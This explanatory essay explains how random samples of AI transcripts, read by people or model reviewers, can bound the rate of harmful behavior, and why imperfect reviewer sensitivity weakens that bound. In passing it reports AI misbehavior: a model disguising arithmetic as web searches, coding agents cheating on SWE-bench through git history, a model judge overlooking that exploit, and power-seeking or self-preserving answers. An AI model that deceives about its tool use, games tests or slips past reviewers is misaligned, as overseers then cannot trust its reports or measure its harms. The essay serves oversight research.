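# Random transcript audits with open-ended review: how far they bound harmful AI behavior of any kind

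## What a random transcript audit is

A random transcript audit is a method for estimating how often an AI system behaves harmfully in real use. The developer takes a random sample of stored interactions, has people or other AI models read them, and counts the ones in which something went wrong. Suppose a chatbot company draws 10,000 conversations at random from one month's traffic and gives each to a reviewer, whose only question is whether anything is wrong. The reviewers flag a few oddities, and a second reader checks these and finds none harmful, so the count is zero.

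The developer would like to use that zero to draw a conclusion about the whole month. The sample could easily have missed something rare, so the true rate may well be above zero. But a high rate is now implausible. A standard calculation gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000, the highest harm rate still compatible with the sample at 95% confidence. For a service with a million conversations a month, that allows about 300 harmful ones. The bound is attractive because it seems to apply to harmful transcripts of all kinds together (a type-agnostic bound), since nobody told the reviewers which harms to look for. It even seems to cover unnamed harms, meaning kinds of harmful behavior that nobody had described or listed when the review took place.

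The closest published exercise is *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* by two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026). They took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had 15 models from four companies respond to them. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then judged whether each response contained any misaligned behavior, without a list of problems to work from. It returned a yes or no, a short justification and a description of the issue. Sheahan and Carroll used the results to rank models. The developer in the example wants to go further and use the same kind of review to put a limit on a rate.

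### The parts of an audit

The unit of a random transcript audit is the transcript, the stored record of one interaction. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a transcript can contain: the user's messages, the model's replies, calls to tools such as a web browser or a terminal, the output of those tools, timestamps, error codes and, in some systems, the model's written reasoning.

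Reviewers need the whole interaction because a problem may not be visible in any single message. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an assistant that ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue when it could have done the next step. Any one of those replies looks fine. In *SEAM* (2026), a higher-stakes test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, one page contains a fact about a person and another contains a fact about what the agent is to book or confirm. Only the combination reveals the hazard. Annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 pages from harmful versions and 3 of 144 from harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. A model that saw the full set of pages distinguished harmful versions from harmless ones well.

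The sampling frame is the set of transcripts from which the sample can be drawn. Reviewers never see transcripts outside the frame, so the bound does not apply to them. Real frames can be much narrower than "a month's traffic". In an OpenAI study of ChatGPT, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with a file attachment. They describe their rates as most representative of that filtered traffic. Routine data cleaning also narrows a frame. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their analysis, which was sensible for their purpose, but in an audit for harm this step would discard any run that broke off because the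 agent had damaged something.

The developer draws transcripts at random from the frame, so that each has a known chance of selection. The simplest scheme gives every transcript the same chance. Williams and colleagues drew uniformly from user turns, so a conversation with forty turns had forty times the chance of a conversation with one. Unequal chances are not a problem as long as the developer records them and weights the results accordingly. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling some rare but important cases, such as mental health crises, at a higher rate.

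Random drawing is a slow way to find problems. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that ranks an agent's actions by how distinctive they are of one model or setting, and tests it on coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. A person who followed the ranking reached the first confirmed case of cheating at about the fourth action, compared with about the ninety-first under uniform random drawing. But the ranking gives no estimate of how common cheating is, because it is designed to put suspicious actions first.

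The reviewer may be a person or a model. Human review is slow, since reading 10,000 transcripts at five minutes each, which may be too little, takes more than 800 hours. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) began by manually reading WildChat transcripts and encountered hard analytical questions, complex code, and conversations that switched between languages. They concluded that reviewing one transcript thoroughly can require extensive research and is often feasible for a person only with AI assistance, and they had two models do most of the labeling under their supervision.

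Reviewers flag anything they judge to be wrong. Some flags are mistaken, so a second reader checks each one before it is counted. *One note in three* (2026) applies this rule to AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from a patient's visit. It counts only verified findings, 618 across three products. Some of the notes recorded that the patient denied swelling and redness, although the patient had reported inflamed knees and the examination confirmed the inflammation. Williams and colleagues likewise count a suspected new kind of misbehavior only after independent adjudication confirms it.

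The last step is to count, using the same unit that was sampled. *One note in three* tallies findings by type, and one note can hold several findings, so dividing the number of findings by the number of notes would overstate the share of faulty notes. To bound the rate of harmful transcripts, the developer counts once each transcript that has at least one confirmed harm.

### Open-ended and checklist review

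In open-ended review, the reviewer answers the question "Is anything wrong here?" In checklist review, the reviewer goes through a fixed list of named problems and decides whether each is present. Williams and colleagues used a checklist to measure rates for 20 categories, including harassment, unsafe assistance with self-harm, and false claims to have finished a task. Checklists let the developer test how well reviewers detect each item and compare rates from month to month.

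Their weakness showed with GPT-5.1. It developed a habit OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which it used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. No one was tracking this behavior when it first appeared. A reviewer with a checklist could have asked whether the model misstated a tool's output and reasonably answered no, since the tool did run and the sum may have been right. An open-ended reviewer might notice that the search contained only a multiplication and find that odd. In the later GPT-5.4, the behavior occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 assistant turns, so a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain three or four cases on average.

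Tests that a developer writes before release have the same limitation as checklists. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a general account of the Williams study, notes that developers need to know in advance which harms to measure and tend to build tests around situations where problems have already occurred. Williams and colleagues use the two forms of review in sequence, first searching for unfamiliar misbehavior, then adding whatever they find to the list and measuring its rate with a fixed procedure.

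### Why complaints, ratings and filters give no rate

A developer already receives reports of bad behavior with little effort, but they are a poor substitute for a random sample. In each reporting channel, some cases are more likely to be reported than others, and the developer does not know what share of all cases is reported.

In Potts and Sudhof's random sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, someone who counted user complaints would have missed about half of the failures or more, and could not have learned how many from the complaints themselves. Their model annotator found some kind of failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Only 12% were plainly visible failures, and the rest were mixed. Many of the conversations had a single user message, which left no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible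 share falls to 50%. These figures cover failures of every sort, most of them far from harmful.

Collections of incidents have the same defect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one system of automated agents, acknowledges that its collection contains only failures that were eventually detected and that its frequencies are not population estimates.

User ratings can misrepresent how common harmful behavior is, and potentially harmful conversations can even be rated better than average. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with the AI model Claude that had the potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their view of reality. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, although they rated some forms of disempowerment well below it once the distortion had taken hold. A developer who read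 only the thumbs-down conversations would therefore have undersampled this problem. *Wink* (2026), which studies the misbehavior of coding agents, found that its categories held in sessions users had disliked. To estimate how common each category was in general, it ran a classifier for each one on 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 sessions. This gave rates only for the kinds of misbehavior it had already named.

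Automatic filters select transcripts by pattern. To find out how often models had refused to carry out security exercises, Dubois and colleagues searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading by hand then found clear refusals that contained none of those words. A subtler filter has the same problem in a milder form. Sheahan had models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and these were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. Worsening mood is therefore a good place to look for problems, but the share of violations in those conversations is not the share in all traffic, and the search misses any harm that leaves users content.

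### Sensitivity and false alarms

A random draw removes selection by users and filters, but the reviewer still picks out some transcripts and passes over others. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 sampled transcripts contain a harm.

| | Transcript contains a harm | Transcript contains no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | 30 (harm found) | 200 (false alarm) |
| **Reviewer does not flag it** | 20 (harm missed) | 9,750 (correctly passed) |

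Sensitivity is the probability that a reviewer flags a transcript that contains a harm, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. A false alarm is a flag on a transcript that contains none. The second look covers only the flagged transcripts in the top row, removing the 200 false alarms and leaving the 30 harms. Nobody rereads the bottom row, so the 20 missed harms remain undetected. In the clean audit, the top row is empty, at least after the second look, and the developer cannot tell how many of the 10,000 transcripts contain a harm.

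Sensitivity can also differ for each kind of harm, and it can depend on what the reviewer has heard about. SWE-bench is a set of software repair tasks on which some agents found the official solution by running "git log", a command that lists a project's recorded changes. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model rated it non-suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after they gave it the report of the exploit. This is one example with one model, so it gives no sensitivity figure, but it shows that a reviewer can see a harm and fail to flag it. Williams and colleagues divide coverage into a sample-size problem, which drawing more transcripts solves, and an auditing problem, which is whether the review is sensitive enough to find the misbehavior. More transcripts do not help if the reviewer misses every instance.

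### What counts as harmful

The table's columns treat each transcript as either containing a harm or not, so the audit needs a standard for what counts as a harm. The developer can use a published specification of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, or a policy on what users may do with the product. Or it can leave the decision to the reviewer's judgment.

The choice of standard changes the count. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for help with a message that pressed another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant cautioned against asking for money, then wrote a polished version. Sheahan classes this as participation in a usage policy violation but probably not a violation of the Model Spec. Sheahan and Carroll left the standard to their model judge because companies draw different lines around permissible content. They acknowledge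 that, as a result, an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. They got nearly the same ranking when they repeated the comparison with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

Written standards can omit a harm that nobody foresaw, which is a drawback when the bound is meant to cover harm of any kind. A reviewer's own judgment doesn't have this gap in principle, but it also picks up many faults that hardly anyone would call harms. Potts and Sudhof's annotator found failures in 63% of the older conversations and in up to almost 10% of newer models' replies to a sample of the same prompts. If reviewers flagged every such failure, no audit of 10,000 chats would find zero problems, so someone has to set a threshold of seriousness. Sheahan's judges, for example, score each issue from 0 to 7, and a count of zero means that no issue scored above the threshold the developer chose.

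Reviewers disagree even when they apply the same specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge the same 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and most disagreements came from different readings of the principles. These responses came from a stress test, so reviewers would probably disagree less about ordinary traffic. *SpecEval* (2025) found smaller differences between judges, but the choice of reviewer may still matter more than the choice of specification. Swapping one company's specification for another's moved nearly all scores by no more than 0.05, while two judges who applied the same specification to the same model could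 differ by more than 0.09.

### Three views of a clean result

The developer with 10,000 clean conversations could take any of three views. The most favorable is that the sample covers every harm reviewers would recognize on reading it, even if no one has named it. A more skeptical view is that the sample covers only the harms reviewers actually flag, so a harm they consistently miss could be common in the traffic while the count stays at zero. The third is that as AI reviewers improve, they will miss fewer of the harms in the transcripts.

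## Why one random sample can bound every harm that reviewers recognize

The most favorable view of a clean audit depends on a short probability argument. A harm is recognizable if reviewers would flag it on reading the transcript, even if no one has a name for it. We assume for now that reviewers never miss a recognizable harm, although real reviewers sometimes do. The only remaining error is then sampling error, and the developer can calculate how large it is likely to be.

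### From zero findings to an upper bound

Let p be the share of transcripts in the sampling frame that contain at least one recognizable harm. A transcript drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, only about one in 22,000 audits of 10,000 transcripts would find them all clean, so a developer who gets that result can reject that rate. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the same result would occur 37% of the time, so the developer cannot reject that lower rate.

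The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) presented the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. An established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients in a report on a new agent had the reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk, so the new agent could still be far worse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) return to this example in *The Role of Informative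 Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the same reminder to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations, and recommended the formula for samples of more than 30. The textbook margin of error does not help here because it depends on the observed rate and shrinks to zero when there are no events. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the usual approximations cannot be applied when no adverse event has occurred, and that medical reports commonly leave out the confidence interval.

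For an audit that finds nothing, the numbers are as follows.

| Transcripts read, none harmful | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Harmful transcripts still possible per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.002996% | 0.003% | about 30 |

The formula does not include the amount of traffic, so ten thousand clean transcripts give the same limit on the rate for a service with a million conversations a month as for one with a billion. The limit improves noticeably only when the sample is a large part of the frame. A developer who reads a random 10,000 of 20,000 transcripts and finds nothing harmful can conclude with 95% confidence that at most four of the 20,000 are harmful, or 2 in 10,000. If five or more were harmful, a random half would contain none of them less than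 5% of the time.

Physicists often have to set limits on events they have not observed, and one of their reference texts, the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), treats the 95% as a property of the procedure. If a developer audited many months this way, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of them. For any single month, the bound either holds or does not. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the numerator from 3.0 to 4.6, so the developer needs only about 50% more transcripts for the same limit.

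### When the audit finds something

If the second reader confirms one harm, the upper bound becomes the rate at which a sample of this size would contain one harm or none only 5% of the time. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson devised this method, which works for any count. When the sample is large and the rate is low, the bound is approximately a constant divided by the sample size, n. The Particle Data Group lists the constants as 3.00 for no events, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. For 10,000 transcripts, the bounds are about 3, 4.7, 6.3 and 7.8 in 10,000.

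A few confirmed harms thus weaken the bound but don't make it useless. With three, a developer would need a sample of about 26,000 transcripts to get the same limit, 3 in 10,000, that a sample of 10,000 with no harms would have given. But it has to choose the sample size before it sees the count. If it keeps adding transcripts until the bound looks acceptable, it gives itself several chances at a lucky result, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The Particle Data Group warns of a related mistake, which is looking at the data before deciding whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided interval.

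An upper bound is deliberately high, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler and colleagues rework the contrast-agent example with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the data came in. Their prior has the old agent's risk as its expected value and allows a 5% chance that the new agent is more than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

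Their argument matters most when people compare rates. Suppose an old model has 300 clean transcripts and a new one has 20 confirmed harms in 10,000. The upper bounds are 1% for the old model and 0.29% for the new one, so comparing bounds favors the model known to cause harm. The argument is weaker against using the bound as a limit on unnamed harms, because an informative prior needs some past experience of the rate, and the developer has little for harms that nobody has described. Winkler and colleagues also show that priors meant to express ignorance can give quite different answers when the count is zero. The most common of these priors, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives almost the same bound, 3/(n + 1).

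### Why the bound needs no list

The rate p is the share of transcripts that contain at least one recognizable harm of any kind. Every transcript with a particular kind of harm counts toward p, so no single kind can be more common than p. If at most 3 in 10,000 transcripts contain any recognizable harm, then at most 3 in 10,000 contain a given kind. This bound holds for all kinds at once, however many there are, with the same 95% confidence.

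The bound on H7 holds even if nobody had described H7 when the reviewers read the transcripts. Suppose that a company reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts from March and finds no harm. In September, a researcher describes a new harm, in which a chatbot encourages users who mention a family quarrel to cut off contact with the relative. If the reviewers would have flagged such a conversation in March, the March sample already limits the harm's rate for that month to 3 in 10,000, so nobody needs to reread the transcripts.

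Before it drew the sample, the company had fixed its question, which was whether anything was wrong, and the harm described in September was already one possible answer. The audit therefore avoids the problem with hypotheses framed after seeing the data, which statisticians usually distrust because it is easy to pick one that happens to fit.

A developer could instead test for fifty named harms separately. With 10,000 transcripts and no findings, each test gives a limit of 3 in 10,000, but running fifty tests makes it more likely that at least one misses a harm by chance. If the developer used a separate sample for each harm and every true rate were at the limit, there would be a 92% chance that at least one test found nothing. To be 95% confident in all fifty limits together, the developer can require 99.9% confidence in each, which raises each limit to 6.9 in 10,000. Adding these gives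 a limit of 345 in 10,000 on the total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that, in general, combining several rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism.

A single test of "anything wrong" gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the total and for each kind of harm. A developer with a checklist of fifty harms could get the same limit for those harms by counting the transcripts with at least one box ticked, since this also counts all the harms together, but it would have no limit on a fifty-first harm. Williams and colleagues set a separate limit for each new type of misbehavior. They allowed for up to ten types and assumed that reviewers would notice a type once it had occurred ten times, which gave a threshold of 0.00286% from a sample of about 700,000. A single test of "anything wrong" on a clean sample of that size would give about 0.0004%, but only if reviewers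 notice the first occurrence.

The bound on the union says little about grave harms when minor faults are common. If reviewers count every clumsy or slightly inaccurate reply and find 1,000 in 10,000 transcripts, the bound on the union is about 10.5%, and a grave harm that nobody has named is limited only by that same figure. If the developer sets a threshold of seriousness before the count, it can apply the bound to grave findings alone, still without listing kinds of harm.

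### How often a new kind of harm would appear

When an audit finds harms, the developer will also want to know whether it has found most of the kinds of harm that exist. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a problem of this form while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. They wanted the probability that the next draw would belong to a kind absent from the sample, which statisticians call the missing mass. Biologists use it to decide how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given share of genetic variants, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

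The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n. If we remove one transcript from the sample and treat it as the next to arrive, it shows a new kind only if no other transcript contains that kind, meaning the kind was seen exactly once. If we do this for each transcript in turn, the share that show a new kind is the number of such kinds divided by n.

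Suppose that 10,000 transcripts contain 40 confirmed harms, one per transcript. Twenty are of one kind, eleven of another and four of a third, and the remaining five are each of a kind that appeared only once. The estimated chance that a further transcript contains a new kind of harm is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, so the developer should expect to read about 2,000 more transcripts before finding one. Since about 0.4% of transcripts are harmful, roughly one in eight further harmful transcripts would be of a kind the developer has not yet seen.

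This estimate has no safety margin, and it rests on a count of only five. If audits of this size found ten such kinds on average, about one audit in fifteen would find five or fewer. Guarantees that hold for every possible population are much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 transcripts, that is an error of about 0.8 percentage points, or about sixteen times the estimate in the example. Estimation is much easier than in the worst case when nearly all transcripts are clean, but the developer cannot prove from the sample alone how many very rare kinds the traffic contains. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing mass has a reliably small relative error for every population.

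The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide harms into kinds. If they treated each of the 40 findings as unique, the estimate would be 0.4%, and if they put them all under "bad advice", it would be zero. The union bound avoids this problem because it counts transcripts without sorting them by kind. The Good-Turing estimate is also zero after a clean audit, but that guarantees nothing, so the developer has to use 3/n instead.

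Most importantly, the estimate covers only kinds of harm that reviewers recognize. If they never flag a kind, it can't be counted among the kinds seen once, however common it is. The 0.05% figure is therefore the estimated chance that the next transcript contains a new kind of harm that reviewers would flag.

### What the developer has to assume

The bound requires a random draw. The first 10,000 conversations on a Monday morning are not a random sample of the week, even if nobody chose them for their content. A computer should pick the transcripts at random, and the reviewers should read every one it picks. If they skip transcripts that are very long or in a language they cannot read, the bound covers only the kinds of transcript they did read.

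The formula (1 − p)^n holds even when conversations are not independent, as when one user in a mental health crisis has forty harmful conversations in a week. It only requires the draws to be independent, and the random number generator ensures that. By the time of the audit, the period's transcripts already exist, and each one either contains a harm or does not. Suppose that 300 of a million conversations are harmful. Whether they belong to 300 users or to three, a randomly drawn conversation has the same chance of being one of them, and a random sample of 10,000 misses them all about 5% of the time.

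Clustering does matter if the developer samples users and then reads everything they wrote. Suppose the million conversations come from 10,000 users with 100 conversations each, and all 300 harmful ones belong to three users. A developer who picks 100 users at random also reads 10,000 conversations, but has about a 97% chance of missing all three users. If it finds no harm, the sample size for the rule of three is the 100 users, so the developer can conclude only that at most 3% of users are affected.

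Even with a simple random sample of transcripts, the bound limits only the share that are harmful, not how the harm is distributed across people. Three hundred harmful conversations could mean that 300 people were each harmed once, or that a few people were harmed repeatedly over months.

The developer must also define the period, because a sample drawn from March supports a conclusion only about March. If traffic was about equal from month to month, twelve clean monthly samples of 10,000 can be pooled to give a limit of 2.5 in 100,000 on the average rate over the year. The rate in one month could still be higher than that, and the limit for any single month remains 3 in 10,000.

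A claim about April also assumes that the model and the way people use it stay much as they were in March. No sample from March can settle whether they do, so a developer that wants to rely on the bound has to keep sampling. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may account for some of the variation. Clustering is a problem here too. If one user's conversations made up most of the harm in March, the rate in April depends heavily on whether that user comes back.

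### Rare catastrophes and the size of the sample

If a service has a million conversations a day and reviewers find no harm in a random sample of 100,000, the upper bound on the share of harmful conversations is 0.003%. That still allows up to 30 harmful conversations a day, or about 11,000 a year. This would be tolerable for some harms, but even one conversation that helps someone with a mass-casualty weapon could be too many. The bound doesn't reflect this difference because every harmful transcript counts equally, however much damage it does.

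A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen about every ten days on this service. The sample of 100,000 would have a 1% chance of containing a case, and a sample of a million would have about a 10% chance. To bring the upper bound down to one in ten million, the developer would have to read 30 million transcripts and find no cases. At five minutes each, human reviewers would need 2.5 million hours. Models could do it much faster, but 30 million transcripts is everything the service handles in a month, so reading them would amount to monitoring all traffic.

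Sampling at a higher rate where catastrophes seem likely mainly helps with harms the developer can anticipate. Suppose that a filter picks out 10,000 of a million conversations because they touch on weapons or pathogens. The developer reads all of these and a random 10,000 of the others, and finds no harm. It now knows that none of the selected conversations contains a recognizable harm, but its upper limit on conversations with any kind of harm is still about 297 in the million. If it had found no harm in 10,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole million, the limit would have been about 300. With 20,000 drawn that way, it would have been about 150.

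Another approach, used in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is to extrapolate from near misses. A model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so a query that got a harmless answer may still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary audit doesn't measure it, because it records only whether the model's one answer was harmful.

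Their method first measures the elicitation probability q for each of several hundred or a thousand test queries, either by generating many answers and counting or by computing how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. It converts each q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), and keeps the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

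log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is that share, and a and b come from fitting the line to the ten scores. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They also forecast how often models with different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

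These results suggest that a developer can learn something about an event too rare to appear in its sample. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an audit of 900 transcripts would give no information about a harm that occurs once in 90,000. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, under the assumption that queries in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test. That assumption is least secure for deliberate misuse, because people who are trying to get around a model's safeguards change their queries when an attempt fails.

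The method also requires the developer to specify the target behavior before measuring any probability, precisely enough for a program to check thousands of answers for it. For the dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues checked for a particular sentence or keyword. A developer could use "a model reviewer finds something wrong" as the target, but the forecast would probably be of little use for catastrophes that nobody had specified. The ten highest scores would mostly come from queries that provoke ordinary faults, and there is no reason to expect a line fitted to those scores to predict how often something much worse will happen.

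## Why the bound says little about harms that reviewers do not recognize

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that reviewers flag every recognizable harm they read. On the skeptical view, reviewers may miss harms in the transcripts they read, so the limit on harm depends on how often they do.

### Dividing by sensitivity

Let s be the reviewers' sensitivity and p the share of transcripts that contain a harm. A transcript enters the final count only if it contains a harm and the reviewer flags it, so each random draw adds to the count with probability s × p. (The second reader has already removed the false alarms.) The rule of three applies to this product. If the count is zero after n transcripts, s × p is at most about 3/n, which means that

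p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound on harm after 10,000 clean transcripts | Clean transcripts needed for a bound of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 200,000 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.05 who reads 10,000 transcripts gives the developer as much information as a perfect reviewer who reads 500. If the sensitivity is zero, the audit finds no harms even if every transcript contains one.

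The s in this formula covers the whole procedure, from the first reading to the final count. If reviewers flag 60% of harms and the second reader wrongly dismisses a tenth of those, s is 0.54. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a more extreme loss in tests of an automated agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A model judge scored each test conversation on the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 such notes, 114 of them about the order-confirmation step or the contents of the cart. It had no score for problems like these, so it marked down brand voice in 113 of the 114 cases. A separate automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed, and it failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. All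 220 conversations passed, so none of the suspected bugs was counted as a failure.

Financial auditors distinguish the same two sources of error. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that oversees audits of US public companies (PCAOB), defines sampling risk as the error from examining only some items. Everything else is nonsampling risk, including the chance that an auditor examines a document and fails to recognize the misstatement in it. Only sampling risk shrinks as the sample grows. According to the standard, planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That is plausible in accounting, where the rules define a misstatement in advance, but a reviewer looking for unnamed harms has no such definition.

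### Separate limits for named and unnamed harms

Reviewers are unlikely to be equally good at spotting all harms. They have read about the named ones, and may have seen examples. Suppose they flag 80% of transcripts with a named harm and 10% of those with an unnamed one, and that no transcript contains both. After 10,000 clean transcripts, the developer knows that

0.8 × p(named) + 0.1 × p(unnamed) ≤ 0.03%

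Named harms could appear in at most 0.0375% of transcripts, and unnamed harms in at most 0.3%. The limit on all harm together is also 0.3%, since in the worst case every harmful transcript contains an unnamed harm. On a service with a million conversations a month, that limit allows up to 3,000 harmful conversations, ten times the figure from the simple rule.

A single overall sensitivity would hide this difference. If 90% of harmful transcripts contain named harms, reviewers catch 73% of all harmful transcripts and the limit is 0.041%. If only 10% do, reviewers catch 17% and the limit is 0.18%. The developer cannot choose between these limits without knowing how much of the harm is unnamed, and it was auditing to find that out.

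A larger sample partly compensates for poor sensitivity. Increasing the number of clean transcripts from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the limit on unnamed harms from 0.3% to 0.03%. But the sensitivity of 0.1 is an average over many kinds of harm, and very different reviewers can have the same average. One might flag any unnamed harm about one time in ten. Another might always flag the tenth of harmful transcripts that resemble something familiar and never flag the rest. For the second reviewer, the extra 90,000 transcripts tighten the limit on harms that were already easy to see but give no limit on the others.

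Such systematic misses seem likely whenever a reviewer has a reason for passing over a harm. If a model considers looking through a project's change history routine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the SWE-bench example, it will probably consider the next instance routine too.

The distinction also matters for Williams and colleagues, whose threshold for new types of misbehavior assumes that the audit notices a type once it has occurred ten times. If each occurrence independently had a 50% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in ten would be 99.9%, and the assumption would be safe. At 10% per occurrence, the chance would be 65%. If the auditing model never flags that type, the chance is zero regardless of how often it occurs. As evidence for the audit's sensitivity, they report that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they describe this evidence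 as limited because it concerns one relatively prevalent behavior.

### Correcting for false alarms and misses together

A second reader can check 200 flags by hand, but a model judge that reads a whole month of traffic may raise hundreds of thousands. The developer may then prefer to correct the total statistically. The standard method comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

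Let f be the share of transcripts that the judge flags and a the false alarm rate, meaning the chance that it flags a harmless transcript. Flags come from both harmful and harmless transcripts:

f = s × p + a × (1 − p)

Solving for the harm rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

In the earlier example, reviewers flagged 230 of 10,000 transcripts, 30 of them harmful and 200 harmless. So f is 2.3%, s is 60% and a is 200/9,950, or 2.01%. The formula gives 0.5%, or 50 transcripts. This is correct and includes the 20 harmful transcripts that reviewers missed.

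Several recent papers apply the estimator to language models that act as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it where one model marks another's answers as correct or incorrect. People label a smaller set of similar answers to estimate the judge's error rates, and the confidence interval accounts for the limited size of both sets. In a simulation, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. The corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval around the judge's raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator requires a judge that does better than random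 guessing.

At the low rates of harm that matter in a safety audit, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. In the example, assuming a false alarm rate of 2.2% would have given an estimate of 17 harmful transcripts, and assuming 1.8% would have given 86. To measure a false alarm rate of 2% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the developer would need about 76,000 transcripts that it knew to be harmless. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the estimator into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance, and illustrates it with a tolerance of 25%. For a tolerance of one in 1,000 and a judge with 60% sensitivity and 2% false alarms, the test would have to distinguish a flag rate of 2% from one of 2.058%. Checking the flags by hand avoids this problem because it removes false alarms even if their rate is unknown.

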